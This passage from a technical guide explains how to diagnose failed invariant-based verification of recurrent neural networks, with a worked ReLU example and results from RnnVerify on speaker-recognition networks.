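| The candidate bound is true but not inductive | Invariant check is SAT | Increase k, or add a condition that excludes the unreachable state |
| The template is too weak | No slopes pass the invariant check, or the tightest ones fail the property check | Add constant terms, bounds on sums or differences, or case distinctions |
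| The verifier ran out of time | Neither SAT nor UNSAT | Narrow the ranges, split the query or allow more time |

When a property check returns SAT, either the property is false or the template may be too weak to prove it. With ReLU(m/2 + x) and a slope of 1, for example, the check at step 5 fails for output limits of both 1.9 and 3. The limit of 1.9 is false, because five inputs of 1 produce 1.9375, but the limit of 3 is true. Unrolling the network to five steps distinguishes the two cases because the unrolled query is exact.

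For longer sequences, running the network on many sampled inputs is a quick way to look for a violation, but finding none does not prove the property. Methods that use only approximate bounds can also be inconclusive. When Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm finds a violation using intervals alone, it returns "unknown" instead of "false", because the network might never reach the violating state.

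RnnVerify finished all of the undecided speaker-recognition queries from 2020, so timeouts don't explain them. Jacoby and colleagues say that either the networks were vulnerable or the proofs needed more expressive invariants. RnnVerify generally proved fewer properties at longer lengths, but there were a few exceptions. For example, it proved 24 properties of N4,0 at length 6 but 25 at length 7. Jacoby and colleagues traced these exceptions to numerical instability in the MILP solver or the verifier, so it may be worth repeating a failed query with different solver settings before changing the template.
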